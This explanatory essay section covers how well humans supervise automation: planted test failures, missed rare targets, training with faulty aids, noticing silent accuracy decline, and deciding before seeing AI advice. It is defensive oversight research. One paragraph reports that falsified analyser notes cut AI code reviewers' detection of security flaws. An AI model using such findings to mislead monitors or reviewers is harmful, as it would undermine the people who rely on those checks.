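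Without such tests, an airport would rarely learn about a weapon that a screener missed, so a careful screener and a careless one could have equally clean records. Planted images provide a known number of targets to compare with the number the screener finds.

The comparison needs many images. A screener who finds 18 of 20 images has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval is about 85% to 94%. Managers can learn something about a whole checkpoint fairly quickly, but they should be slow to judge one person on a few weeks' results.

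A planted failure measures the operator and not the machine. The rate of harm from failures that nobody catches is

rate of undetected failures = rate of failures × (1 − detection rate)

If the machine that labels paint tins gets 1 batch in 100 wrong and an inspector catches 90% of planted errors, about 1 batch in 1,000 will leave the factory with the wrong labels. The test measures the inspector's 90% catch rate, but the firm has to find the machine's error rate another way. The estimate is also valid only if real errors are about as easy to see as the planted ones.

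### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The researchers varied how often a tool was present:

| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people who seldom found anything gave up sooner and so missed more than four times as many. This resembles what happened when people supervised automation that rarely failed, except that here no machine was helping with the search.

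The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The images were identical, so they cannot explain the difference, but the radiologists also knew that the second session was a test.

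People miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare, but some of these errors in simple experiments are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had pressed "no target" out of habit and noticed at once. But the effect persisted when Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used more realistic images of luggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They concluded that rarity had made people less willing to say that they saw a weapon, but had not changed their ability to tell one from a harmless object.

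Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice worked when targets were common and people learned after each image whether they were right. The benefit continued when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with 125 newly trained American airport screeners. The screeners found more threats when threats were common, and they did better in a final low-frequency block, after a burst of such images, than in the first three. Practice during the test may explain some of the improvement, and the study does not show whether a burst in the morning would still help by the end of a shift. The experiment with coding agents tentatively suggests that people's alertness fades soon after a visible failure.

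Threat image projection also makes targets more common, but not by much. If the software adds a weapon to 1 bag in 50 and real weapons are much rarer, the screener sees a target in about 2% of bags, which is still in the range where Wolfe's volunteers missed many. A much higher rate would slow the queue, because staff have to deal with every false target. Brief practice sessions away from the queue avoid this delay.

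### What planted failures leave untested

Operators can learn to recognise a test. A pasted picture may have unusual edges or overlap the bag in an impossible way, and images from a small library will start to repeat. A screener who has learned what the planted guns look like will score well but may be no better at finding real ones.

A test may also cover only part of the job. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts. Such tests involve the body scanner, the physical search and the staff's response to an alarm, as well as the X-ray image. Their results can differ greatly from those of tests that use only X-ray images, even if both are accurate.

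The more serious limit is that somebody has to think of the failure before planting it. An inspector on the Royal Majesty could have unplugged the GPS antenna in open water, left the speed and heading inputs connected, and waited to see how long the officers took to notice. This would have exposed the missing alarm as well as the officers' habits. But an inspector who unplugged everything would have set off the autopilot's alarm and concluded that the ship was well protected. A premortem or a hazard analysis can therefore help inspectors choose which failures to plant.

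Planted faults must not cause the harm they imitate. A picture of a bomb is harmless, and a dangerous command shown to someone supervising a coding agent is safe if the software will never run it. But an airline could not disable a sensor on a flight with passengers, so such tests have to take place in a simulator, where operators usually expect something to go wrong.

### Training with a machine that fails

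Skitka had reduced commission errors, but not omission errors, by explaining both to participants. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried showing people the failures instead. They trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All of them heard that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it give some wrong diagnoses during training.

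The training reduced complacency, in that people who had seen the aid fail later looked at more of the readings they needed to verify its advice, though still not all of them. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and these tended to be the ones who had checked least. Too few people made this commission error to show whether the training had reduced it. A companion experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey suggested that the benefit is narrow, because people who had experienced missed alarms in training became more watchful for missed alarms but no more careful about checking diagnoses.

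More checking would not prevent every commission error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that people sometimes followed wrong advice after looking at the readings that contradicted it. Some had discounted the readings, and others seemed not to have taken them in. Training with failures is a good way to teach operators that a particular function can fail, but an organisation should not expect it to prepare them for a different kind of failure.

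### Noticing a gradual decline

Machines sometimes become less accurate without failing conspicuously. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how much worse an aid has to become before people report it. Sixty people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches, using an aid that was either 75% or 90% accurate in training. Its accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without warning. Participants checked each answer and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

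After 100 images, an aid that started at 90% had to lose 4.59 points before a typical participant had an even chance of reporting a decline. For the aid that started at 75%, the figure was 2.52 points. This might suggest that people watch a poor machine more closely, but the statistical model also gives the chance that they would report a decline when there was none:

| Actual loss of accuracy | Chance of a report, aid starting at 75% | Chance of a report, aid starting at 90% |
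|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the poorer aid were more likely to report a decline, whether or not one had happened. People with the better aid made fewer false reports but missed more small declines, perhaps because they attributed the first few extra errors to chance.

They had some reason to. If errors occur independently, an aid that is still 90% accurate will make 15 or more errors in about 7% of runs of 100 cases. Even a perfectly attentive person therefore needs many cases to tell a small decline from bad luck, and participants were unlikely to manage it after 20 images. Tan and colleagues recommend that software summarise the machine's recent performance so that operators can see scattered errors together.

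Summarising errors would help only where somebody finds out which answers were wrong. The participants checked every image and knew they were looking for a decline, but the paint technician who had stopped inspecting batches would have no errors to summarise.

### Deciding before the machine answers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi proposed that reviewers of AI agents record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then change their answer, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they disliked the designs that helped most, and people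 who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from them than others.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Giving a provisional answer first did not increase the time they took.

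Deciding before seeing the machine's advice does not fully protect people from its influence. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells first judged every image alone, and the AI still influenced their final answers considerably. Deciding first is most useful where the machine's advice is often wrong in ways that a person can detect. It would not have helped the Royal Majesty's officers if their own first estimate had come from the same GPS.

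Similar problems arise when the checker is another machine. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave AI models code to inspect for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. The researchers also had models verify each note separately, then showed them the notes that had proved false. This improved one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

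The methods in the table below would probably work best together, because most of the tests of operators need someone to identify a possible failure first.

| Method | Assumption it can expose | Cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA with leading indicators | Unstated conditions in the design and its surroundings, and changes in them later | High: trained analysts and continued monitoring | Moderate for finding hazards; weak for preventing accidents |
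| Premortem | A weakness that someone on the team suspects but has not mentioned | Low: a short meeting | Moderate for lowering confidence; limited for better plans |
| Key assumptions check | A premise that was once true or that nobody has stated | Low: a meeting and a written list | Weak: little direct testing |
| Planted failures | That operators will notice a particular fault | Moderate: realistic faults and many trials | Strong that people miss rare targets; moderate that bursts of practice help |
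| Training with failures | That operators will verify the machine's advice | Moderate: a simulator and training time | Moderate for more checking; weak for fewer errors |
| Deciding first | That a person's judgement is independent of the machine's | Low to moderate: extra effort, and users may dislike it | Moderate for less reliance on wrong advice; mixed for overall accuracy |
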